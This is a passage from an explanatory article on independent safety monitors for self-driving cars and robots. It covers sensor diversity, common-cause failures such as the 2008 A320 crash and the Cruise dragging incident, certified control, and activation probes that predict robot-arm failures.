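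NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, contains 24 requests, several of which would be worth making about any monitor of this kind. NHTSA asks which conditions the detector cannot recognise, and how much time passes between an obstruction coming into view, the detector recognising it and the alert. For two versions of the detector, it asks how many correct alarms, false alarms and misses there were, and how many training examples contain fog, glare or dust. It also asks whether Tesla's efforts to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility changed how many real hazards the software detects. Another question is about the alert, which Tesla changed from red to yellow in 2024, when it also removed the chime.

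According to NHTSA's summary of the earlier stage of the investigation, Tesla announced a different solution to glare in April 2025, a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the resulting degradation. If the technique uses the camera's raw light measurements instead of a finished picture, it is compatible with the information limit, because producing the picture may discard differences that the raw measurements still contain. It would help less in thick fog or dust, which scatter the light before it reaches the lens.

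Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer. On 6 August, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those on photon counting and unnecessary braking. The investigation still appears to be open. An AI-generated Chinese article of 5 December 2026, *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* by 试驾备忘录, describes it as under way and reports no outcome.

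### The case for cameras alone

Unlike Tesla, nearly all companies that develop self-driving cars add radar and laser sensors to their cameras (Fortune, 2024). Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that radar made the cars worse. In a post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, he wrote that vision had become so good that radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio, and that humans drive with eyes and biological neural networks. He made the same argument in private messages quoted in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), but conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision". According to Electrek, he justified relying on cameras alone by saying that no such radar existed at the time. Electrek, which is strongly critical of Tesla on this subject,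 replies that high-resolution radar is now widely available.

Musk has a point about sensor fusion, the merging of several sensors into one picture of the surroundings. In principle a second sensor can never lower TV, because software could always ignore it, but in practice software that merges a good camera with a crude radar may rely on the wrong one when they disagree. A monitor doesn't have to merge them, because its radar could stay out of FSD's picture and serve only to brake or to warn the driver. The radar's noise would then cause false alarms, which engineers can count and weigh against the additional hazards the radar detects. Whether the false alarms would be frequent enough to rule the design out depends on the particular radar, so Musk's general argument doesn't settle it.

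The comparison with human eyes is less convincing for a monitor. In a car with FSD, the supervising driver is the last safeguard, but the driver's eyes depend on the same visible light as the car's cameras. Fog and glare impair both, so the backup is weakest in the conditions that disable the system.

Tesla may itself have studied the question. NHTSA's requests in July included all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA says appears relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of driving by cameras alone. Electrek infers from the title that the document shows radar catching hazards that cameras miss, but says it does not know what the document contains.

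### Two sensors that agreed with each other

A second sensor of the same type protects against random defects but not against common-cause failures. Two sensors that fail together can give matching readings that make both seem correct, as happened on XL Airways Germany flight 888T in November 2008.

The aircraft, an Airbus A320, was about to return to its owner at the end of a lease, and the seven people on board were on a flight to check its systems. *Information Sheet I*, from the French air accident investigators (BEA), reports that angle-of-attack sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving in level flight at about 32,000 feet and stayed stuck for the rest of the flight. These sensors measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle becomes too large, the wing stalls, so the aircraft's computers normally intervene before that point. The crew lost control while testing this protection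 on the way back to the airport. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing everyone on board.

Three days before the flight, workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft without properly shielding the sensors. Water got into at least two of the three and later froze, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the BEA's final report. *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008* explains that the blocked sensors made the stall protection inoperative. The crew slowed down and waited for the protection to activate, but it could not. The final report also lists the crew's lack of training for such flights and the test's low altitude among the contributing factors.

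According to figures Albright cites from the BEA report, the two sensors froze at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, angles consistent with cruising flight. Comparing them would have shown a difference of less than half a degree, too small to cause concern. Comparing all three would have made matters worse if the computers followed the majority, because they would have rejected the only sensor that still worked. The two sensors agreed because water had entered both and frozen at about the same time, while the aircraft was flying steadily. Engineers usually take such agreement between duplicate sensors as a sign that both are healthy.

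Calculating the angle of attack from the aircraft's weight and speed could have exposed the fault, since these roughly determine the angle it needs to stay level. As the A320 slowed down, that angle rose, while the two frozen sensors still showed about 4 degrees. Rinsing the sensors does not affect this calculation, though other faults, such as a blocked airspeed probe, could.

### Sensors that work differently

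For a vehicle that drives by camera, radar is the most physically different sensor a monitor could use. A camera depends on light from the sun or lamps, whereas radar emits radio waves and measures their echo. Darkness and glare therefore don't affect radar, and fog and dust affect it much less than a camera. However, radar gives a coarser picture, and large metal objects can confuse it. Lidar emits laser pulses and times their return, so it works in the dark, but fog, snow and dust scatter its light as they do the light that reaches a camera. Cameras and lidar can also both fail to detect clean glass.

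Sensors on the same vehicle have a good deal in common, even if they use different physics. The same wet snow can cover a radar and a camera behind one windscreen or on one bumper, and a single knock can misalign both. They may also share a power supply and a clock.

Calibration, the record of where each sensor sits and which way it points, is a less visible connection between sensors. If a sensor's bracket bends by one degree, an object 50 metres away appears almost 90 centimetres to the side, enough to make a stopped car seem closer to the next lane. Engineers can conveniently calibrate a radar by adjusting its output to match the camera's, but if the camera is misaligned, this copies its error to the radar, and the two then agree on the wrong position.

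| Sensor the monitor uses, beside the system's cameras | What this separates | What the two still share |
|---|---|---|
| Second camera of the same type | Random defects in one unit | Light, weather, design, mounting, power |
| Lidar | Dependence on outside light | Fog, snow, dust and clean glass; mounting, calibration, power |
| Radar | Dependence on light of any kind | Wet snow or mud on the vehicle; mounting, calibration, power |
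| Roadside sensors | Viewpoint, mounting and power | Weather over the whole junction, position reference |
| Safety laser scanner with its own controller | Perception model, planner and main computer | Clean glass, drops in the floor, battery, vehicle frame |

Sensors outside the vehicle would remove several of these connections. In *Connected Vehicle Perception Monitoring*, Castelino, Rothemann and colleagues propose that cars and roadside units broadcast the objects they detect. A pedestrian's phone could also report its position. A monitor would combine these reports and compare each car's list of objects with the combined list. If the roadside unit and three cars report a cyclist whom a fourth car has not detected, the monitor could switch the fourth car to a fallback system.

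Castelino and colleagues describe a concept and a plan to test it in simulation, but report no measurements. They point out that a monitor outside the car has its own computers and power, but may be too slow to act in time and can check only what the car transmits. They suggest combining it with a monitor inside the car, which has access to far more data. A vote between the four cars has the same weakness as the vote between the A320's sensors if all four use the same manufacturer's cameras and software, because they may all overlook the same cyclist.

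Safety-rated laser scanners on mobile robots are the most established form of separation. The scanner sweeps a beam across a plane close to the floor, and its separate safety controller stops the robot if the beam hits anything inside the protected zone. The scanner doesn't need to tell a person from a pallet. When the question is whether something solid is within two metres, the two distributions hardly overlap, so TV is close to 1 and a simple device can have few misses and few false alarms.

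These scanners can also detect when they are blinded. They check their own front window for dirt and stop the robot if there is too much. The scanner and the planner often run from one battery, but if the battery fails, the robot stops too. A shared part matters for safety only if its failure can make the scanner miss a hazard. Here both failures stop the robot, which is nearly always safe for a slow robot on a level floor.

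The separation is weaker in the many robots that also pass the scanner's readings to the navigation software, which uses them to work out where the robot is and what lies ahead. The planner can't interfere with the scanner through this connection, so the hardware remains separate in the usual engineering sense. But both now depend on the same laser beam, so anything that doesn't reflect it is missing from the planner's data as well. A tabletop above the scanning plane is also missing, unless the robot has cameras that look higher up. The planner and the safety controller can also share a speed measurement. On robots like ABB's, the protected zone grows with speed, so if both read speed from one faulty wheel sensor, the robot may drive too fast while the zone stays too small.

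### Can two sensing systems' failure rates be multiplied?

An influential argument for diverse sensors in cars is that their failure rates multiply. Weast (2020) makes this argument on behalf of Intel in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles*. He objects to merging camera, radar and lidar into a single picture, because a car designed to need all three may not cope when mud covers the front camera. He instead proposes two complete subsystems, one that can drive with cameras alone and one that can drive with radar and lidar. He calculates that if each averages 10,000 hours before a failure that matters for safety, the two together average 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million hours, which exceeds his target of 10 million. He estimates that each subsystem could be verified in a few months with a fleet of 100 cars.

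The calculation has a unit error. Probabilities can be multiplied, but hours times hours gives square hours. If Weast had counted in days, the same multiplication would have given about 174,000 days, or 4 million hours, which misses the target. The correct result also depends on how long each failure lasts. If two subsystems fail independently, each once every M hours on average and for d hours each time, both are out of action at once about every M²/(2d) hours. With M = 10,000, Weast's 100 million hours corresponds to half-hour failures. If each failure lasts one second, the figure is 1,800 times higher. If each lasts a day, for example because nobody notices a misaligned radar, it drops to about 2 million hours.

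A bigger problem is that Weast assumes the two subsystems fail independently without measuring whether they do. Both drive through the same snowstorm, and the previous section's argument about uneven difficulty applies to them as much as to two programs. If a fraction β of a subsystem's failures (the beta factor) have a shared cause, such failures occur once every 10,000/β hours. If β is 1%, that is once in a million hours, ten times too often for Weast's target. To reach the target, at most one failure in a thousand can have a shared cause, even if the subsystems never fail together by coincidence.

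A test fleet that verifies each subsystem in a few months can't establish this. At one failure per 10,000 hours, observing a thousand failures of one subsystem takes 10 million hours, and on average only one of them would then be a shared failure. Weast calls that much driving infeasible and wants to avoid it by multiplying the subsystems' failure rates. Under his proposal, a car with two complete subsystems can keep working when a lens is muddy, and engineers can test each subsystem on its own. But multiplying the rates requires showing how rarely the subsystems fail together, which is just as hard as demonstrating the whole system's failure rate directly.

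Ten million hours of driving may be easier to collect than Weast suggests. He equates it with 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour, but the correct figure is 300 million. Tesla has said, in a post that NHTSA quotes, that its worldwide fleet drives half a million miles every three and a half minutes, which would be 300 million miles in about a day and a half. If a fleet of that size carried both subsystems and recorded their outputs, it could find every case in which one detected an obstacle and the other did not. But comparing the outputs would not reveal cases in which both missed an obstacle, such as a stopped lorry, because the records would match. Those failures would be discovered only through a crash, a driver who brakes, or some third source of information.

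## Monitors that share the system's perception model

A self-driving car may merge data from its cameras, radar and lidar into a single list of objects, with their positions and speeds, before anything checks its plans. Usually, the planner uses this list to choose a trajectory, and a checker tests the trajectory against the same list. The checker therefore cannot react to a person whom the perception model has left out, even if every sensor recorded her clearly. Engineers can do more about this kind of failure than about a blinded camera, because the information needed to detect the person is still in the sensor data.

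### A valid proof and a crash

The best-known rules for such a checker are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driving-technology company Mobileye. NVIDIA's Safety Force Field does a similar job. Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*, describe both as filters that pass on only commands within a safety envelope. When one car follows another, RSS requires a gap of at least

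d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

Here v is the following car's speed, ρ its reaction time, a its maximum acceleration during that time, and b the minimum rate at which it will then brake. The car in front travels at speed w and brakes no harder than B. If the following car starts with this gap and responds with at least this braking when the gap becomes too small, it cannot hit the car in front.

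For a person standing in the lane, w is zero. If the car also holds its speed while it reacts, the formula becomes vρ + v²/2b. At 12 metres per second (43 km/h), with a reaction time of half a second and braking of 6 m/s², the required distance is 6 + 12 = 18 metres.

Suppose a pedestrian stands in the lane 40 metres ahead, next to a parked van, and the perception model merges the two into one object at the kerb. The planner therefore treats the lane as empty and proposes to continue at 43 km/h. The checker tests whether every listed object in the lane is more than 18 metres away. No objects are listed there, so the trajectory passes, as it does in each repeated check, several times a second, as the car approaches. If the model never separates the pedestrian from the van, the car hits her at 43 km/h. If it separates them when she is 10 metres away, the checker immediately orders full braking,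 but the car covers 6 metres before the brakes act, and braking over the remaining 4 metres slows it only to about 35 km/h.

The proof remains valid, but it assumes that the list includes every object in the lane at its true position. Chow and colleagues add that RSS checks normally run as the last phase of planning, not in a separate component, so the rules may share more with the planner than its object list.

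The checker can catch nearly all the planner's mistakes but almost none of the perception model's, so its coverage depends on where the dangerous failures start. *Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars* (Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues) cites a study of nearly 160,000 disengagements, events in which a self-driving test car stopped driving itself. Perception errors directly caused 21% of them and may have contributed to another 53%. If dangerous failures had the same causes, a flawless rule checker would catch somewhere between 26% and 79% of them. This range is only a rough guide, since many disengagements are harmless.

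Duplicating the car's computers would not help much either. In California's disengagement reports for 2021, Fu and colleagues found that faults, such as a crashed program, caused a fifth as many disengagements as functional insufficiencies, where everything works as designed but the design is not good enough.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then drove on, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it. She survived with severe injuries.

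Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and published a redacted version of Exponent's report. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the report's timelines into one sequence, which is shortened here.

| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---:|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian, in view of the robotaxi's camera |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi loses track of her, and from then on recognises her only intermittently |
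| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The software commands steering and braking |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, which slows the car |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The car's collision detection subsystem triggered the drive away from the crash. Its job was similar to a safety monitor's, though it was not a separate monitor, because it determined whether the car could move after a crash. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), it selected a response based on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was.

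The subsystem took the location of the impact from the perception system's track of the pedestrian. According to passages of the Exponent report that the blogger Dan Luu quotes, the track placed her at the side of the car when she was in front of it. The software therefore registered a less severe side collision and pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. Like the rule checker, the subsystem worked as designed but relied on a false description of the scene.

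The car's sensors had recorded more than the subsystem used. The car's body blocked much of the lidar's view of the pedestrian, but her feet and lower legs were visible to the left side camera throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. A monitor with different perception software might have found her in the same images.

Signals that didn't depend on recognising a pedestrian worked better. The car braked before the impact because it had detected occupied space ahead, without having to identify the object. The dragging ended because the left front wheel was spinning against the pedestrian's body. According to Luu's notes, the car's software wrongly attributed the mismatch in wheel speeds to a failed sensor. The car stopped as a result, when it could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

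Remote staff could also see what had happened, but the car started moving again after a twentieth of a second, before they had connected. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed their permission to move, and *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) makes the same recommendation. People who watch the video don't depend on the car's object track, but their review helps only if the car waits for it.

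Cruise said its car "unavoidably struck" the pedestrian, but by Koopman's reading of the Exponent report, the car would have avoided her entirely if it had braked when she entered the lane. Cruise also listed a map error as a contributing factor, because it kept the car from detecting that it was already in the outermost lane. Cruise estimated that the software defect could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven just over 5 million miles, so road testing would probably not have revealed the defect. Cruise recalled the software on all 950 units and said the updated version would have kept the car stationary. It described the remedy only as an update to the collision detection subsystem, so it is unclear whether the new version relies on the same object track.

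### A second perception network

One remedy is to give the monitor its own perception network. How much this helps depends on how often the two networks make mistakes on the same images. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) measured this in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, using pairs of small image classifiers. Some pairs recognised handwritten letters, and others sorted small photographs into ten categories of animals and machines. They varied whether the two networks in a pair had the same training images, the same architecture and the same method of setting their initial weights.

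Only the choice of training images much affected the correlation φ between the two networks' errors. On the letters, φ was 0.71 when the networks learned from the same images and 0.58 when they learned from separate sets. On the photographs, it fell from about 0.74 to 0.65. Changing the architecture or the initial weights had almost no effect.

An error correlation of 0.58 makes the second network a rather poor backup. The letter networks trained on separate images were each wrong about 10% of the time. At that correlation, the second network would be right on only about 38% of the images that the first got wrong, compared with about 90% if their errors were independent. Comparing their answers might reveal a few more errors, because both networks can be wrong but choose different letters.

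The networks' confidence did not help identify the shared errors. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the images by how uncertain the two networks were. Among the eighth of images with the most uncertainty, φ was between 0.23 and 0.45, depending on the task and training. Among the images with the least, it was close to 1, so when one network was wrong, the other nearly always was too. Some of these images may have been mislabeled. But a monitor that accepts an answer because both networks are confident in it would miss such errors.

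The researchers also tried to train the networks to fail differently by penalizing each for giving the same wrong answer as the other. A mild penalty lowered φ to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point. A severe penalty brought φ below 0.3, but mainly by making the networks less accurate. Their average accuracy fell from over 91% to about 72%.

Giving the networks different inputs worked better. In another experiment, five networks each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, and the average correlation was only about 0.25 without any penalty. At least one network was right on 97% of the digits, although independent errors would have brought this close to 100%. The networks were also individually less accurate than those in the letter experiment, at 70% to 82%, which confounds the comparison.

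None of these correlations carry over to a modern car, because the images were tiny, the networks were simple, and their error rates would be unacceptable on the road. The general pattern is still plausible, and the coding agents that Ron and colleagues tested in 2026 also made many of the same mistakes, even when they came from different makers. For a vehicle's monitor, separate training data and a different sensor look more useful than a different architecture.

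Fu and colleagues compared entire driving systems instead of single networks, running Baidu's Apollo, Autoware.Auto and comma.ai's openpilot through the same simulated scenario. They found that even an advanced system had weaknesses that a less advanced one could cover by taking control at the right moment. The simulation was open-loop, meaning the software's decisions did not move the car, so the study couldn't measure how many crashes such switching would prevent.

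### Comparing modules with each other

A car with several perception modules can also check whether they agree. If the lidar module reports a truck and the camera module reports an empty lane, at least one of them is wrong. A monitor can slow the car without identifying the faulty module, but it has to do so, which is harder, if the car is to keep driving normally.

Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2021), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, adapted a theory from the 1960s about computers that test each other. Each module is a node in a graph, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first tests the second. A healthy module gives correct test results, while a faulty one may give any result at all. The graph is κ-diagnosable if the results always identify every faulty module, provided there are no more than κ of them. For n modules this requires that

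- κ is at most (n − 1)/2
- at least κ other modules test each module
- for every whole number p from 0 to κ − 1, any group of n − 2κ + p modules tests more than p modules outside the group.

The first condition requires a majority of healthy modules. If two of three modules fail and each reports the other as healthy, the results look the same as if only the third had failed. The second ensures that a module and all its testers can't fail together without exceeding the fault limit. The third requires enough tests between different groups that two different sets of suspected modules can't explain the same results.

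Antonante and colleagues applied this to Apollo in a simulator, using separate object lists from the camera, lidar and radar, and a fourth list that combined them. Four modules can be at most 1-diagnosable. Also comparing each list with the one from the previous moment gave eight nodes and raised κ to 2. However, each node stands for one module at one moment, so a camera that misses a truck twice in a row already counts as two faults. If the combined list copies the camera's mistake both times, there are four faults, which is more than κ.

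The test scene reproduced a 2020 crash in Taiwan, in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove into an overturned truck. A truck blocked the lane in 20 of the 40 simulated runs, and Apollo failed to detect it and crashed in 14 of those 20. Usually the camera module missed the truck and the combined list then omitted it. Antonante and colleagues report that their monitor would have prevented nearly all the crashes, warning of them an average of about four seconds before impact.

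Depending on the conditions, 92% to 100% of the serious alarms came before an imminent collision. In each condition, this percentage and the false-alarm percentage add up to 100%, so the figures appear to measure how many alarms were justified, not how many imminent collisions the monitor detected. Rain had the highest rate of false serious alarms, about 8%, because Apollo sometimes misidentified wet road as an obstacle.

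In another test, the researchers fed false GPS readings to the software that estimates the car's position. Their monitor detected every fault, but it identified the faulty modules in only 46% of cases, and in none when it used data from a single moment. The GPS error had spread to the position estimate, so there were two faults in a graph that could identify only one.

Consistency checks also miss errors that the modules share, because they detect only disagreement. The A320's two frozen sensors exposed this weakness. If the camera, lidar and radar modules all discard objects of an unfamiliar kind, their lists agree, and there is no fault under Antonante and colleagues' definition.

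### Asking the system for evidence

Chow and colleagues propose an architecture called certified control, in which the main system must give the monitor a certificate instead of a list of objects. The certificate contains the proposed action and sensor readings that show the action is safe. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the main system can select from them but can't alter or invent them.

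To drive straight ahead, for example, the main system selects lidar points from across the lane. Each point is evidence that a laser beam reached that point unobstructed. The monitor checks that the points lie beyond the stopping distance, span the lane and leave no large gaps.

This would stop the car before it hit the pedestrian next to the van. The laser beams that reach her come back from a short distance, so the main system can't use them to show that the lane is clear. If it leaves them out, the certificate has a gap where she stands. The monitor rejects the plan either way, even though it contains no pedestrian detector. An object list, by contrast, would look the same whether the main system had missed her or the road was empty.

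Chow and colleagues tested the idea on a one-tenth-scale model racing car. They dropped confetti in front of it to imitate snow, and the main system filtered out those reflections and still submitted enough points for the car to continue. When they made the filter too aggressive, it also discarded plastic cables that stood for fallen branches, and the monitor found the gaps and stopped the car. The monitor has 82 lines of code, compared with 2,231 for the main system's part, so the monitor is far easier to verify.

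The permitted gap sets the size of the smallest obstacle the monitor is certain to catch. With the paper's settings, the monitor could rule out obstacles as narrow as 3.5 centimetres at 3.7 metres, or 90 centimetres at 96 metres, the stopping distance at 70 mph. Beyond about 53 metres, a person half a metre wide could therefore fit into a permitted gap. At the 18 metres needed in the city example, the gap is about 17 centimetres. Stricter settings require more points and more time to check them.

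The monitor still shares the lidar with the main system, so in front of clean glass the certificate can contain genuine, signed evidence that the path is free when it isn't. The monitor can also miss thin horizontal objects, such as parking barriers, that fall between two rows of laser beams, and it can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size.

Lane markings are harder to certify than physical obstacles because they are a convention. The main system submits a camera image with the lane lines it reports, and the monitor checks that they are parallel, a plausible distance apart and visible in the image. On recorded drives with openpilot, these checks caught several errors but also rejected correct lines that were faded or hidden behind other cars. Reflected sunlight on a concrete barrier could pass as a lane line, so Chow and colleagues added lidar points to show whether the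 line lies on the ground. But the main system's own software estimates where the ground is, and the monitor has to rely on that estimate.

Guajardo and colleagues extended the certificate to whole scenes, using five checks, including whether the points assigned to one object are close together and move at a similar speed. One of their simulated tests resembled the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The monitor would have braked, but in that run the main system had correctly separated the bicycle from its surroundings. The test therefore showed that the monitor could enforce a braking distance, but not that it could catch a perception error like Uber's.

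Their version also weakens the rule that only positive evidence counts. The main system has to represent the sky, and anything beyond the lidar's range, as points at infinite distance. A nearby surface that returns no echo could then look like open space.

### False alarms and disagreements

The usual objection to a second perception system is that it will often stop the car for nothing. Suppose each of two systems falsely detects an obstacle in the car's path once every 100 hours. If the car brakes whenever either system detects an obstacle, it will brake for nothing about once every 50 hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would then brake for nothing about 200 times a day, and hard braking on a motorway can cause a crash. If the car brakes only when both systems agree, there are far fewer false alarms, but the car won't brake for a pedestrian whom either system misses.

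Voting doesn't solve this because, as Fu and colleagues point out, different designs give different outputs even when all of them are working properly. Two good planners may pass a parked van on slightly different paths, and two good detectors may draw its outline differently. The monitor therefore needs tolerances, and wide tolerances can hide a real disagreement.

Several designs reduce the number of disagreements that matter. Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024), in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, compare camera and lidar objects only inside a zone that depends on the car's speed and steering, so a disagreement about a distant tree has no effect. They tested this on a model car in a laboratory but measured no rates. Antonante and colleagues' monitor treats a mismatch in the car's own lane as serious and one in another lane as minor. In traffic,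 about two-thirds of its alarms were minor and were not followed by a collision. Stopping the car for each of these would have been intolerable.

In the design by Mehmed and colleagues, the commander and the monitor each calculate the free space around the car, and the commander plans only within the space that both have calculated to be free. The monitor therefore rarely rejects the commander's plans. If either one detects an obstacle that isn't there, the car slows down or steers around it early instead of braking hard at the last moment. Although the commander uses the monitor's results, this kind of sharing can't hide an obstacle that either of them has detected, because the common space lies entirely within the free space that each one found.

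Certified control handles false alarms differently. The main system uses its full sophistication to work out that snow is not an obstacle, and the monitor checks only the result. The car still stops when the evidence is poor, as with faded lane markings. False alarms are therefore a good reason not to brake at every disagreement, but a weak reason to use a single perception model, because the car would then have nothing to check a mistaken object list against.

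### What Waymo and Mobileye have described

Waymo, which runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States, uses a separate monitor, but its published descriptions suggest it shares at least part of the system's perception. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one network that fuses camera, lidar and radar data, and another that interprets camera images using knowledge from Google's Gemini model. Both feed a decoder that generates the car's trajectories and "signals for trajectory validation". A separate validation layer on the car then checks the trajectories.

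Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a layer that tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop if a trajectory risks a collision. Waymo calls the layer independent and "AI-based" but does not disclose which sensors or object lists it reads, or whether it has its own perception network. If the layer relies only on the decoder's signals, a pedestrian whom the shared networks miss could be missing from both the plan and the check. If it also processes raw lidar data, it could catch some of those cases.

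In Waymo's development process, the models that drive, simulate traffic and evaluate the driving all derive from one foundation model. Waymo says that without a strong evaluator, which it calls the Critic, the driving software would risk "grading its own homework". But because the Critic derives from the same model as the driving software, it may overlook the same hazards. Waymo also reports that fewer, larger models work better than many specialised ones, which gives developers a reason to share models more widely.

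Mobileye's True Redundancy design separates its channels more clearly. According to Fu and colleagues, it uses the split Weast proposed, with one channel for cameras and another for radar and lidar, and each channel builds its own model of the surroundings. This removes the shared object list, but both channels may still have learned the same concept of an obstacle.

Waymo reports that its cars have less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. This is strong evidence about the safety of the car as a whole, but it doesn't show what share of dangerous trajectories the validation layer catches. The record could be good because the driving software rarely produces dangerous trajectories, or because the layer catches many of them. To distinguish these explanations, Waymo would have to publish how many dangerous trajectories the layer has rejected and how often it approved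 a trajectory that led to a crash.

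## Monitors that read the system's internal representation

Some monitors share even more with the system than an object list. They read the activations, the numbers calculated inside its neural network, and raise an alarm if these look like a sign of trouble. Developers use such monitors even though they have no sensors or perception of their own, which might make them poor backups. One reason is that they need almost no extra computation, since the network calculates its activations anyway. The activations can also contain information that the output leaves out. For example, a perception network that reports open floor may have come close to reporting a person, and its list of objects wouldn't show this.

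### Two ways to score activations

The simplest such monitor is a linear probe. Developers run the system on many cases, record the activations e₁ to eₙ at some point in the network, and label each case as dangerous or harmless. They then fit one weight w for each activation, plus a constant b, so that this score is high for the dangerous cases and low for the harmless ones:

score = σ(w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ + b)

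The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose there are only two activations, with weights of 2 and −1, and b is −1. Activations of 0.2 and 0.5 give 2(0.2) − 0.5 − 1 = −1.1, which σ converts to a score of 0.25. Activations of 1.5 and 0.3 give 1.7 and a score of 0.85, which would trigger an alarm set at 0.8. Real probes have thousands of weights, but the calculation is the same.

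Fitting a probe takes examples of dangerous cases, which may be scarce. An out-of-distribution detector can do without them, because it measures how far the current activations lie from those that the network produced on familiar data. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance. If the activations vary independently of each other, it is

d = √( ((e₁ − μ₁)/s₁)² + … + ((eₙ − μₙ)/sₙ)² )

where μ is an activation's average on the familiar data and s its standard deviation. The full version also allows for activations that rise and fall together. Such a detector responds to unfamiliarity, which is not the same as danger. A new kind of crate may set it off even though the warehouse robot handles the crate perfectly well, while a glass partition that looks like an ordinary open aisle won't.

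A monitor that reads the network's activations has even less information than one that shares its cameras, because no score can recover a difference that the network has already discarded. The choice of layer therefore matters. Early layers retain more of the image, but often in a form that a weighted sum can't use. Later layers are usually easier to read but have discarded more.

### Robot arms that are about to fail

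Vision-language-action policies are large networks that control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. According to *SAFE* (2025), they succeed at 80% to 90% of familiar tasks but only 30% to 60% of new ones. The paper presents a failure detector for these policies, a small network that reads the policy's last layer at every step and is trained on successful and failed attempts at several tasks. The researchers tested it in simulation and on a real robot arm, with 30 successes and 30 failures at each of 13 real tasks. They always kept some tasks out of training to test the detector on unfamiliar ones.

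One version of the detector gave a failed attempt a higher score than a successful one 81% of the time on familiar tasks and 78% of the time on new ones, averaged over four combinations of policy and simulator. Guessing would give 50%. A simpler score compared the Mahalanobis distances to past successes and past failures. In one simulator, it nearly matched the learned detector on familiar tasks (88% against 90%), but it fell to 53% on new tasks, where the detector got 85%. Each of those tests held back only one task per robot, so the exact figures are rough. One would still expect this drop if a new task moves the activations away from all the stored examples, whether or not the robot succeeds.

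An alarm also has to come early enough. In two of the real-robot failures that *SAFE* illustrates, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped out of its gripper. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, suspected that training on whole failed attempts teaches a detector to recognize failures that have already happened. They marked the moment of failure in their recordings and trained their probe only on the steps before it. On new tasks, this improved early detection by up to 30% over the strongest learned alternative.

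Developers still have to choose the score threshold that triggers the alarm. *SAFE* uses conformal prediction, which sets the threshold from the scores of past successful attempts so that a new successful attempt exceeds it with no more than a chosen probability. This guarantees a maximum rate of false alarms but not of misses, and it assumes that the new attempt comes from the same mix of situations as the old ones. Podolinsky and colleagues set targets for both false alarms and early detection. On familiar tasks, both targets held in every trial for which their method could certify a threshold. On new tasks, the false-alarm target held in only 40% to 86% of such trials, though the alternatives met it in at most 21%.

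The guarantee is therefore weakest on new tasks, where the policy fails most often. As in Eckhardt and Lee's model, the same situations are hard for both the policy and the monitor, in this case because they are unfamiliar.

A smaller experiment shows why activations are attractive to monitor, and why a probe's high score may mean little. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, blocked part of a robot's view in simulation, which cut its success rate from 57% to 17%. Within the failed attempts, a linear probe ranked steps just before the failure above other steps 97% of the time. Ranking the steps by disagreement between the robot's actions did no better than guessing, so the activations contained a warning that this measure of behaviour did not. When they made the camera shake instead, the same probe scored only 69%. It also gave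 more than three warnings per attempt in undisturbed scenes, which would make it useless as an alarm. Mahato and Ren add that they fitted and tested the probe on the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the 97% result does not show that it can predict failures in new attempts.

Later work tries to make these detectors less fragile. *SAFECAST* (2026) trains and calibrates the probe on deliberately altered images and instructions, and reports consistent improvements over the original detector. This helps most if developers correctly predict which changes the robot will encounter. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines an activation distance with a check on the robot's actions. The policy plans several movements ahead and makes a new plan before finishing the old one, so the monitor can compare the two where they overlap. If they differ, the policy's choice of action is probably uncertain.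 The activation distance is meant to catch failures in which the plans match but are wrong.

### Unsafe states inside a world model

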